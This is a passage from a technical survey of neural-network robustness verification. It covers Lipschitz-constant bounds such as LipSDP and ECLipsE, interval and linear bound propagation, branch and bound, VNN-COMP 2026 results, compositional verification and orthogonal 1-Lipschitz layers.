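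With a = 2 and b = 1, the product bound is √5 · √2, or about 3.16, while the bound that uses monotonicity is 2. A short calculation proves the smaller bound in the way LipSDP does. Let d be the change in x, u the resulting change in s(2x) and v the change in s(x). The slope restriction puts u between 0 and 2d, and v between 0 and d, so u(2d − u) and v(d − v) cannot be negative. Expanding both sides confirms that

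4d² − (u − v)² = 2·u(2d − u) + 4·v(d − v) + (u + v − 2d)² + 2v².

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the output change u − v is at most 2d in size. The proof depends on choosing the multipliers 2 and 4 so that the remainder is a sum of squares.

LipSDP searches for such multipliers for an entire network. It gives each hidden neuron a non-negative multiplier λ and looks for the smallest number ρ such that

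ρ·‖input change‖² − ‖output change‖² − Σ λ·(neuron's output change)·(neuron's input change − neuron's output change)

is never negative, for activations with slopes from 0 to 1. This must hold for every combination of changes in the input and the hidden neurons, including combinations that the network can't produce. The expression is quadratic in those changes, so the condition is equivalent to a matrix inequality: a symmetric matrix built from the weights, ρ and the multipliers must have no negative eigenvalues. Whenever it holds, √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound.

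Finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that standard software can solve efficiently at moderate size. Every local optimum is also a global one, unlike in the SeqLip search.

LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate multiplier for each neuron, while the faster LipSDP-Layer shares one across a whole layer. In the diagonal example, LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of exactly 1, but LipSDP-Layer gives 2.125 because a shared multiplier cannot compensate for every rescaling of the neurons, as separate multipliers can.

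Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds constraints on pairs of neurons. They described it as the most accurate version, but the added constraints don't hold in general, so its results are not certificates. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −2 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The first input rises by 1 more than the second, but the first output rises by 1 less. The ratio of the output difference to the input difference is therefore −1, but the constraints require it to be between 0 and 1.

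The slope limits also need to fit the activation. Fazlyab and colleagues use the range from 0 to 1 for the sigmoid, but Luo and colleagues prove that its steepest slope is 1/4. Using 1/4 as the upper limit divides the LipSDP bound by 4 for each activation layer, or by 262,144 for nine layers, without extra computation.

Computing time is the main obstacle. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took Fazlyab and colleagues 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 12 minutes with 3,000. They handled deeper networks by splitting them into short sub-networks, bounding each one and multiplying the results. This took about 12 minutes for a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. However, multiplying again reduces each sub-network to a single number, so the bound doesn't account for any misalignment where sub-networks join.

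### ECLipsE: passing a matrix forward

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, avoid both the single large problem and the loss at the joins. LipSDP's matrix has a simple structure because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. They therefore eliminate one layer at a time and replace the large inequality with a sequence of small ones. For activations with slopes from 0 to 1, the sequence starts with the identity matrix M₀ = I and continues with

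Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ,

where Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers for layer i. LipSDP's inequality holds exactly when every Mᵢ is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive) and the last one also passes a test against the output weights.

Kuang and colleagues interpret each Mᵢ as a way of measuring distance. If Δᵢ is the change in layer i's output, the construction guarantees that

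ΔᵢᵀMᵢΔᵢ ≤ Δᵢ₋₁ᵀMᵢ₋₁Δᵢ₋₁.

The measured size of a change never increases from one layer to the next, so the intermediate distances cancel, leaving only the input and output distances. Unlike a single number, the matrix can assign different sizes to changes in different directions.

The function s(2x) − s(x) shows what ECLipsE's matrix adds. If x changes by d, and s(2x) and s(x) change by u and v, the product rule gives only u² + v² ≤ 5d² after the hidden layer, while the matrix gives (u − v)² + 2v² ≤ 4d². The next layer computes u − v, which the matrix limits to 2d and the product rule limits only to 3.16d.

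The decomposition is exact, but ECLipsE has to choose the multipliers one layer at a time. At each layer it solves a small semidefinite program that accounts for the next layer's weights but not those of later layers. ECLipsE-Fast uses one multiplier per layer and computes it with a formula instead of a semidefinite program. In the diagonal example, ECLipsE gives a bound of 1 and ECLipsE-Fast gives about 2.87.

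For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that the running time grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies LipSDP's time by 16 but only doubles the time of the other two. They tested this on a laptop, using random ReLU networks with 80 neurons per layer. The table gives each bound as a fraction of the plain product, with the computing time in brackets:

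| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.765 (303 s) | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.878 (125 s) | 0.881 (0.05 s) |
| 30 | over 15 min | 0.738 (43 s) | 0.861 (393 s) | 0.864 (0.06 s) |
| 50 | – | 0.670 (82 s) | over 15 min | 0.823 (0.09 s) |
| 100 | – | 0.557 (157 s) | – | 0.751 (0.14 s) |

Choosing the multipliers layer by layer barely reduced the bound's accuracy in the cases where LipSDP finished. In another test, on 100-layer networks, ECLipsE-Fast was both faster and tighter than LipSDP-Layer with splitting. Width is a bigger problem for ECLipsE. With 50 layers, it exceeded the 30-minute limit at 300 neurons per layer, while ECLipsE-Fast took only 16 seconds at 1,000.

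ECLipsE improves only modestly on the product. Even at 100 layers, it removes less than half of the bound, or about 0.6% per layer on average. By comparison, Scaman and Virmaux found an excess of roughly a factor of 2 per activation layer in their small trained networks. Xu and Sivaranjani used random networks, which may behave differently, and compared only upper bounds, so the remaining excess is unknown. The improvement was also smaller in wider networks. With 50 layers, ECLipsE's bound was 0.38 times the product at 20 neurons per layer and 0.72 times the product at 100 neurons per layer.

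### Using the input region

A global bound has to allow for the full range of slopes of each activation function. Near a given input, the slopes of many neurons stay within a small part of that range. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses these narrower ranges to compute a local bound for a ball of radius δ around a chosen input.

At each layer, the algorithm runs the central input through the network to find the value entering each neuron. The matrix from the previous layer gives a Lipschitz bound Lⱼ from the network's input to neuron j, so the value entering neuron j stays within Lⱼδ of its central value for every input in the ball. The algorithm finds the smallest and largest slopes of the activation over that interval, uses them to choose the layer's multipliers, and passes a new matrix forward. Narrowing the slope ranges never worsens the best bound that the full matrix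 inequality allows.

For example, if a tanh neuron's input stays between 1 and 2, its slope stays between about 0.07 and 0.42, instead of anywhere from 0 to 1. If a ReLU's input stays positive, its slope is exactly 1, and if it stays negative, the slope is exactly 0. (The formula that Xu and Sivaranjani print for tanh leaves out intervals that contain zero, where the steepest slope is 1. A program that followed it literally could produce false certificates, although their general definition is correct.)

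The biases now matter, because they help determine the central values. The order in which neurons switch on and off also matters. The earlier pair y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y) has a product bound of 10⁶, although z is always zero. In a ball of radius 0.5 around x = 1, the second ReLU's input stays between −1.5 million and −0.5 million. That ReLU has slope 0 throughout the ball, so the local bound is 0. The method does not improve the bound around x = 0, because the interval it computes for the second ReLU's input includes positive values that never occur.

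Xu and Sivaranjani measured how region size affects local Lipschitz bounds for a network with five inputs and 30 layers of 128 neurons. The network used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number (here 0.01) instead of setting them to zero. The product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, about 13 orders of magnitude larger than the norm of the Jacobian at the central input, which was 0.0015. They reduced the radius in steps from 5 to 1/3125. The bound from the most accurate version of their algorithm dropped sharply at radius 1/25, and the bound from a faster version dropped sharply at 1/125. At the smallest radii, both bounds were close to 0.0015. Since the local constant can't be smaller than that, the bounds were almost tight. This happened because the network is nearly or exactly linear in such a small region.

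The local bounds were also tighter in deeper networks. For a network with 60 layers of 120 neurons, the most accurate version's bound over a ball of radius 1 was more than a billion times smaller than the bound from LipSDP-Neuron with splitting. Much of this difference arises because the LipSDP bound is global, so it must hold for all inputs rather than only those in the ball.

If a Lipschitz bound L is valid within distance δ of an image, the certified radius is the smaller of δ and M / (√2 · L), where M is the margin. A small δ caps the radius directly, but a large δ gives a large L. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore tried eight values of δ, from 1/2 to 1/256, on an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers that they had trained to have small slopes. The mean certified radius was 6.14 times larger with their local bounds than with the product bound, which was 236. This ratio indicates the benefit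 more realistically than the factor of a billion, because it compares the radii that a user would get.

A numerical solver can also return multipliers that slightly violate the matrix inequality, which would make the bound invalid. ECLipsE-Gen-Local checks the inequality at each layer and switches to a simpler version of the algorithm if the check fails.

### What the global methods cannot detect

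Rescaling, SeqLip, LipSDP and the original ECLipsE ignore the biases, and Kuang and colleagues construct networks that show how loose this can make the bounds. Each network has an even number d of ReLU neurons, which receive x plus their own bias, and it alternately subtracts and adds their outputs. If all the biases are 1, the outputs cancel and the network always returns zero. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the network's slope is −d/2 for every x between −1 and 1. The weights are the same in both cases, so a method that ignores biases must give the same bound for both. With 100 neurons, that bound must be at least 50, even for the network that always returns zero.

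The excess can multiply across several such layers in a row and grow exponentially with depth. Kuang and colleagues mention an October 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that is meant to reduce some of these losses by combining semidefinite programming with an exponential-time search.

None of these global methods can return a bound smaller than the spectral norm of the product of all the network's weight matrices. The function s(x) = x has a slope of 1, so it satisfies the same slope restriction as ReLU. A bound that relies only on this restriction must therefore still hold if s(x) = x replaces every activation. The network then becomes that matrix product, whose Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm.

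Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP came very close to this limit on MNIST networks with five hidden layers, so no other method using only the slope restriction could have improved much on it for those networks. They also concluded that the true Lipschitz constants were close to the limit, but this does not follow, because a ReLU network's true constant can be far below it. For the pair ReLU(1000x) and ReLU(−1000y), the limit is 10⁶ and the true constant is 0.

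Architecture and norm also limit these methods. LipSDP and ECLipsE apply to fully connected layers, so using them on a convolution requires writing it out as a full matrix, which is enormous. LipSDP assumes that an activation's slope is never below 0, but GELU's slope falls to about −0.13. ECLipsE-Gen-Local accepts negative slopes, but Xu and Sivaranjani guarantee that it finds a solution at every layer only if no neuron's slope range includes both positive and negative values. All these bounds use the l2 norm, and converting one to cover l-infinity changes in a 784-pixel image multiplies it by √784, or 28.

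### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network made of two weight matrices with a ReLU layer between them has a Lipschitz constant of at most a given number ℓ. They show that an algorithm for this problem could also minimise a concave quadratic function over a hypercube, which is also NP-hard. The networks in the theorem have no biases, so accounting for biases would not remove the difficulty.

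No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore answer the question for every network unless P = NP, which remains an open problem.

Despite the theorem, accurate bounds are possible for particular networks, and exact answers are possible for small ones. Kuang and colleagues list several exact methods, including mixed-integer programming, which treats each ReLU as an on-off choice, and branch and bound, which repeatedly divides the problem and discards parts that cannot contain the maximum. Their running time grows exponentially in the worst case. The local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is easy to compute in a sufficiently small ball around almost any input, because each ReLU stays either on or off throughout the ball. The network is then a single linear map, and the constant is the spectral norm of its matrix.

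## Tracking the set of values each layer can produce

Bound propagation can certify robustness without a Lipschitz constant. It tracks a set of inputs through the network, such as every image within a given l-infinity distance of a photograph. For each layer, it computes a region guaranteed to contain every output those inputs can produce. It certifies the decision if the same class has the highest score everywhere in the final region.

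### Propagating intervals

The simplest region is a box, which gives each number its own interval. A certifier can store a box as a centre c and a list of radii r, so that entry i lies between cᵢ − rᵢ and cᵢ + rᵢ. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the standard rules. A linear layer with weights W and bias b produces a box with

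centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Each output is a weighted sum, and it moves furthest from its centre when every input moves by its full radius in the direction that helps. If an output is 3x₁ − 4x₂ and both inputs have radius 0.1, the output has radius 0.7. ReLU never decreases, so it turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

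At the end, the certifier computes an upper bound on each rival's score minus the winner's score. It certifies the decision if every bound is negative. The calculation uses two matrix multiplications per layer, one for the centre and one for the radius, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Unlike the global Lipschitz methods, intervals record where values lie. This helps with the earlier pair y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y), where even the local method of Xu and Sivaranjani does not improve the bound around x = 0. If x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then 1000x lies between −500 and 500, y between 0 and 500, and −1000y between −500,000 and 0. The second ReLU maps that last interval to the single value 0, which is the exact range of z.

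### A square that grows as it turns

Interval bounds can also be very loose where Lipschitz bounds are exact. For example, the points (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1 form a square. Eight rotations of 45 degrees make a full turn and return the square to its original position.

Each rotation is a linear layer with the matrix

W = (1/√2) · [1, −1; 1, 1].

Each row of |W| sums to √2, so the interval rule multiplies the radius by √2 at each step. After eight steps the radius is (√2)⁸ = 16, and the computed box is 16 times as wide as the true square, with 256 times its area. In the l2 norm, a rotation has Lipschitz constant 1, so the product over eight steps is also 1.

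The first rotation turns the square into a diamond, and the smallest box around it has twice the diamond's area. A box can't express that one coordinate must be small when the other is large, so it includes corners outside the diamond where both are large. The next rotation acts on the whole box, including these corners, so the result needs an even larger box. Specialists in interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, call this the wrapping effect.

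The general principle comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It replaces exact sets of values with simpler regions, and each operation with a rule that maps one region to another. A rule is sound if its output region contains every value the operation can produce from the input region. Sound rules remain sound when chained. If region A contains every output of f, and region B contains everything g can produce from A, then B contains every value of g(f(x)).

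But chaining the best rule for each step doesn't always give the best rule for the whole chain. The rule for g has to cover all of A, including points that f never produces. In the rotation example, the final box is 16 times too wide even though every box is the smallest possible for its step. Multiplying Lipschitz constants loses precision for the same reason.

### How the looseness grows with depth

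Mao and colleagues measure this loss for networks made only of linear layers. If the input box has radii ε, the smallest box around the outputs has radius

|W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε,

while propagating a box layer by layer gives

|W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε.

The two radii differ only in whether the absolute values are taken before or after multiplying the matrices. Multiplying first lets positive and negative terms cancel. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the first radius divided by the second, so it is 1 when intervals are exact and 1/16 for the eight rotations.

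With two layers of random weights, tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the hidden layer's width. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of d terms, one per hidden neuron. When the signs are random, the magnitude of this sum grows like √d, while the sum of the terms' absolute values grows like d. For a hidden layer of 500 neurons, tightness is about 0.056, which makes the interval box about 18 times too wide.

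Depth reduces tightness more, because the loss multiplies across layers. Mao and colleagues prove that tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to half the number of layers. For ten layers of 500 neurons, the computed box is at least 1.8 million times as wide as the tightest possible box. Starting with smaller random weights does not help, since it shrinks both boxes by the same factor. In their experiments, untrained ReLU networks showed the same exponential decline in tightness with depth.

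Training can remove most of this looseness. Interval training computes interval bounds for each training image and penalises the network when those bounds fail to certify the correct class. The table shows results for a four-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, with l-infinity changes of up to 2/255. Adversarial training uses attacked images and no interval bounds. IBP-R adds a light penalty based on intervals, and SABR propagates small boxes chosen inside the permitted region.

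| Training method | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Full interval training | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

Full interval training made the bounds about 800 times tighter than adversarial training did, but accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. Mao and colleagues attribute this loss of accuracy to the restrictions that exact bounds place on the weights' signs. For two linear layers, intervals are exact only if all paths between each input and each output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. If the combined matrix is d × d, this leaves only 2d − 1 of its d² signs free to choose, or 19 out of 100 when d = 10.

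The network with the best certified result in the table still has interval bounds about 30 times too wide. This is possible because Mao and colleagues certified their trained networks with a more precise verifier. They took the IBP-R accuracies from earlier work. Tightness matters more for larger input changes. At 8/255, SABR reached a tightness of 0.950 and a certified robust accuracy of 31.2%, compared with 0.124 and 27.9% for IBP-R.

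Training on more precise bounds usually works worse than training on looser ones. Mao and colleagues cite earlier research that found the more precise bounds much harder to optimise.

### Linear bounds keep the dependence

Linear bound propagation avoids the rotation problem by describing every neuron in terms of the original inputs. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues published in 2018. For each neuron, it finds one linear function of the input that is never above the neuron's value and one that is never below it. Linear layers only add and scale these functions, so they lose no precision. After eight rotations, both functions for the first coordinate are x₁, and the final box is the original square.

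CROWN works backwards. It starts with the quantity to be bounded, such as the difference between two scores, and replaces each neuron with a bound in terms of the previous layer until only inputs remain. The result has the form a·x + d. The last step is the only one that uses absolute values. It computes the largest value of a·x + d over a box with centre c and radii r, which is a·c + d plus the sum of |aᵢ|rᵢ.

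The earlier network always returns zero because it adds 50 copies of ReLU(x + 1) and subtracts another 50. For x between −1 and 1, each neuron lies between 0 and 2, so interval bounds place the output between −100 and 100. Linear bounds give 0, because x + 1 is never negative in this range, so each neuron equals x + 1 and the terms cancel.

Precision is lost at ReLUs whose input can be either negative or positive. Verifiers call such neurons unstable. Their graph has a bend, which a straight line cannot follow. If the input v ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, CROWN uses

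αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. For an input between −1 and 1, it passes 1/2 above the true value at the bend.

Now change all 100 biases from 1 to 0. The network still returns zero, but every neuron is unstable for x between −1 and 1. Intervals give an output between −50 and 50. For the upper linear bound, CROWN takes the upper line for the neurons it adds and the lower line for those it subtracts:

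50 · (x + 1)/2 − 50 · αx.

With α = 1/2 this equals 25 for every x. No other pair of lines does better, because at x = 0 any valid upper line is at least 1/2 and any valid lower line is at most 0. The neurons are identical, but the relaxation lets each one lie anywhere between its two lines, independently of the others.

A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good values of α by gradient ascent. As with rescaling, the search can safely stop at any time.

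### Splitting into cases

The remaining gap in the example disappears if the verifier treats x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. Every neuron equals x in the first case and 0 in the second, so the output is exactly 0 in both.

Branch and bound applies this idea to large networks. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative, so that the neuron is linear in each. It then recomputes the bounds for both cases, discards any case it can certify, and splits the rest again. Once a case has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear there and the verifier can check the property exactly. Given enough time, the method either proves the property or finds an input that violates it.

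The number of cases can double with every split. Mao and colleagues report that only about 1% of neurons are unstable for the networks and radii that researchers usually study. In a network of 10,000 neurons, that still leaves 100 unstable neurons, and splitting on all of them could produce 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cases. Verifiers therefore depend on discarding most cases early. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses linear bounds to remove parts of each case that cannot contain a violation, which reduced the number of cases by 96% in some instances. Such improvements can make many practical problems solvable, but the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case.

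### What verifiers could prove in 2026

An annual competition compares these tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Zhou and colleagues note that it also won in 2025.

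Vibecheck placed second, solving 3,108 problems. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets. A problem counts as solved if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
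| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The VGG16 network is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its verification problems, some of which allowed changes to only one pixel. The transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with an operation that is easier to verify. These percentages do not measure how often a verifier succeeds on ordinary images, because the organisers of several sets removed the easy cases.

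Networks trained for certification can still be slow to verify. One wide CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 85.37% and a certified robust accuracy of 60.28% at l-infinity radius 2/255. α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds on another 14.33% of test images, so the true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. A narrower network had a lower accuracy of 83.54%, but it had fewer timeouts and a higher certified robust accuracy of 66.04%.

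These figures use l-infinity distance, so they are not directly comparable with the l2 results for Lipschitz networks.

The competition cannot confirm every proof. A tool that wrongly reports a property as proved loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the designers of those problems had already excluded most images for which an attack succeeded. ACT received ten penalties on other problems. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

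### Joining two verified networks

Regions also give a simple way to combine guarantees for separate networks. Suppose one proof shows that the first network maps every input in a set X into a region R₁, and another shows that the next network behaves as required for every input in a region R₂. If R₁ lies inside R₂, the combined system behaves as required for every input in X. When both regions are boxes, checking this only requires comparing the endpoints of their intervals in each dimension.

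Software engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, since the second proof assumes what the first one guarantees. The two proofs can come from different tools, and a developer can replace the first network without verifying the second again, as long as the new outputs stay inside R₂. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes the approach for systems that combine neural networks with conventional software, and identifies choosing suitable assumptions as the main difficulty. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) divides the work similarly. A neural-network verifier proves that the network meets a specification, and a theorem prover shows that the surrounding machine is safe with any network that meets it.

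Passing a box from one network to the next again loses the dependence between values. Suppose the first network copies a number x between −1 and 1 into two outputs, and the second subtracts one from the other, so the result is always zero. The smallest box around the first network's outputs is the full square, and over that square the second network's output ranges from −2 to 2. Both analyses are exact, but the box between them does not record that the two values are equal.

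The loss of precision depends on where the join falls. If one verifier handles the first four of the eight rotations exactly and another handles the last four, the join loses no precision, because half a turn maps the square onto itself. If the join comes after the first rotation, the final box is twice the correct width. Joining after every rotation makes it 16 times the correct width.

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) uses joins to verify single networks too large for a GPU's memory. Its tool, CoVeNN, divides a network into consecutive parts, favoring cuts that come as late in the network as possible and where few values pass between parts. It first computes a rough box for each part's output, then tries to shrink it.

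In CoVeNN's worked example, the rough box allows two values to range over ±5 and ±10. Sampled outputs stay within ±2 and ±4, but sampling can't prove that all outputs do, so CoVeNN proposes an intermediate box of ±3 and ±5. The verifier cannot prove that box, but its calculations establish bounds of ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough for the second part's proof to succeed.

Duong and colleagues tested this on 140 problems, with 24 GB of graphics memory and a limit of one hour per problem. Used alone, α,β-CROWN solved 11 and another leading verifier, NeuralSAT, solved 14. CoVeNN solved 95 with NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier, but only 45 without the step that shrinks the boxes. On the largest network, with 110 layers and about a million neurons, CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties by dividing the network into three parts, while neither verifier alone solved any. The gain comes from needing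 less memory at a time, since a join can only lose precision compared with an exact analysis of the whole network.

Analysing two networks together can work much better than analysing them separately, when memory allows. One set of problems in the 2026 competition connects an image generator to a second network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the generated image. The pair has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. A box around the generated image would have a separate interval for each of thousands of pixel values, so it would include many images that the generator cannot produce. Treating the pair as a single network preserves how every pixel depends on the same five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems.

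## Networks trained so that the product stays tight

The product of layer constants is loose mainly because layers stretch some directions more than others and lose part of each change at the activations. A designer can build the network from layers for which the product is accurate, instead of computing a better bound for a network where it is loose. Designers usually make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that no layer can magnify a change in its input and the product is at most 1 at any depth. Certifying an input then takes one run of the network, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

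### Layers that preserve length

Dividing every weight matrix by its spectral norm makes the product of the norms 1, but this product can still be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant. The earlier example had W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2) with a ReLU between them. After division by 2, the matrices are diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1), and the block multiplies each positive coordinate by 1/4. Its true constant is therefore 1/4, and a chain of ten such blocks has a true constant of about one millionth. The bound stays at 1 while the function becomes almost flat, so the margins between scores are tiny. The bound is loose by the same factor as before, but the looseness now reduces the margins instead of inflating L.

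Orthogonal matrices stretch no direction more than any other, so neighbouring layers cannot be misaligned. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, which means that all its singular values are 1 and Wx always has the same length as x. When a layer has different numbers of inputs and outputs, the nearest equivalent is a matrix whose rows or columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

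Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that this restriction doesn't exclude any functions in an important case. If a network has one output, no weight matrix has a spectral norm above 1, and the gradient has norm 1 at almost every input, then one can replace each matrix with one whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function.

### Activations that don't lose length

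ReLU wastes sensitivity even between orthogonal layers. Any part of a change that falls on a neuron it has set to zero disappears. The absolute value function is a simple example. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

but the weights (1, −1) entering the neurons and the weights (1, 1) leaving them both have spectral norm √2. Dividing each by √2 to meet the constraint leaves |x|/2, which is only half as steep as the constraint allows.

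Extra depth cannot recover the full slope. Anil and colleagues consider networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations are elementwise and nondecreasing, with slopes of at most 1. If such a network has one output and slope 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. ReLU preserves every change in its input only where all the relevant neurons are active, and there it returns its input unchanged. In training, Anil and colleagues found that constrained ReLU networks kept most of their activations positive, which preserved their slope but made them less nonlinear. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) also reports worse predictions from constrained ReLU networks, because their Lipschitz constants ended up far below the permitted 1.

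MaxMin, also called MinMax, solves the problem by sorting numbers in pairs, with the larger first. Reordering a vector's entries does not change its Euclidean norm, but the order depends on the input, so the function is not linear. To compute |x|, a layer first produces the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the next layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2 to get |x|. Both weight matrices have norm 1.

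The absolute value also works as an activation, because its slope is always 1 or −1. It is equivalent to sorting pairs, up to a rotation. The larger and smaller of a and b are (a + b)/2 plus or minus |a − b|/2, so one can sort the pair by rotating it 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back. With square orthogonal matrices and either activation, the network preserves the length of a sufficiently small change at almost every input, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 and equals the product bound.

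ReLU can also work inside a suitable residual layer. The convex potential layer (CPL) computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) · W ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

which is 1-Lipschitz for any nonzero W. With a single neuron, W = 1 and b = 0, it gives x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed, bounded region. Brau and colleagues describe the case of several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs, as unsolved.

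### Keeping the weights orthogonal during training

An ordinary training step changes the entries of a matrix independently, so the matrix soon stops being orthogonal. Designers prevent this with a penalty, a formula that can only produce orthogonal matrices, or a different update rule.

**Penalty.** The training loss gains a term (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², where the norm here adds up the squares of all the entries. If β and the step size are both 1/2, a gradient step on this term alone is

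W ← W + ½W(I − WᵀW).

With a suitable step size, a gradient step on the orthogonality penalty turns each singular value σ into (3σ − σ³)/2, so a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four steps. Brau and colleagues point out that this update is identical to a classical algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. During training, the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, so they end up only close to orthogonal. If fifty layers each have a norm of 1.01, the product of their norms is 1.64, so a certifier must use bounds on the actual norms rather than assume they are 1.

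**Parameterisation.** The optimiser can instead adjust an unconstrained matrix V, from which a fixed formula computes the weights. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If V is the column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and

W = [0.6, −0.8; −0.8, −0.6].

Each column has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the columns are perpendicular. W reverses every direction that V spans and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. A single layer cannot produce every orthogonal matrix, since W is always symmetric, but two reflections in a row can make a rotation. For convolutions, Lai and colleagues use a Fourier transform to split the operation into a small matrix for each frequency, then apply the formula to each matrix.

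Some older parameterisations cut off an infinite series or use an iterative method, and Lai and colleagues warn that the resulting layers may not be 1-Lipschitz. They saw one such method lose orthogonality from an ordinary random starting point. *Orthogonium* (2026) describes a software library with tested implementations of many such layers.

A parameterisation can also target a tighter bound than the product. Sandwich layers, for example, generate only weights that satisfy LipSDP's matrix inequality, which uses the fact that ReLU never decreases. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) trains under a semidefinite constraint directly. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so the paper splits the constraint into one condition per layer. The exact solution of each condition is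 the square of that layer's spectral norm, so the split constraint gives the product bound again.

**Optimisation on the set of orthogonal matrices.** The third method starts with orthogonal weights and uses an update that keeps them orthogonal. If G is the gradient of the loss, a basic version is

W ← W exp(−αA), with A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW),

where α is the step size and exp is the matrix exponential. Swapping the rows and columns of A reverses its sign, and the exponential of any such matrix is orthogonal. In two dimensions the update is simply a rotation. Suppose αA = [0, −0.1; 0.1, 0]. The exponential turns W by 0.1 radians and preserves all lengths. The simpler update W(I − αA) would also stretch every vector by 0.5%, and a thousand such steps would stretch them by a factor of about 145.

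LipNeXt, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, uses an adaptive version of this method. The exponential is slow to compute, so for small steps Hu and colleagues keep only the first few terms of its series. In exact arithmetic, the shortest truncation stretches a vector by at most about one part in five million per step. They also reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data. Rounding is a larger concern, because they train in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

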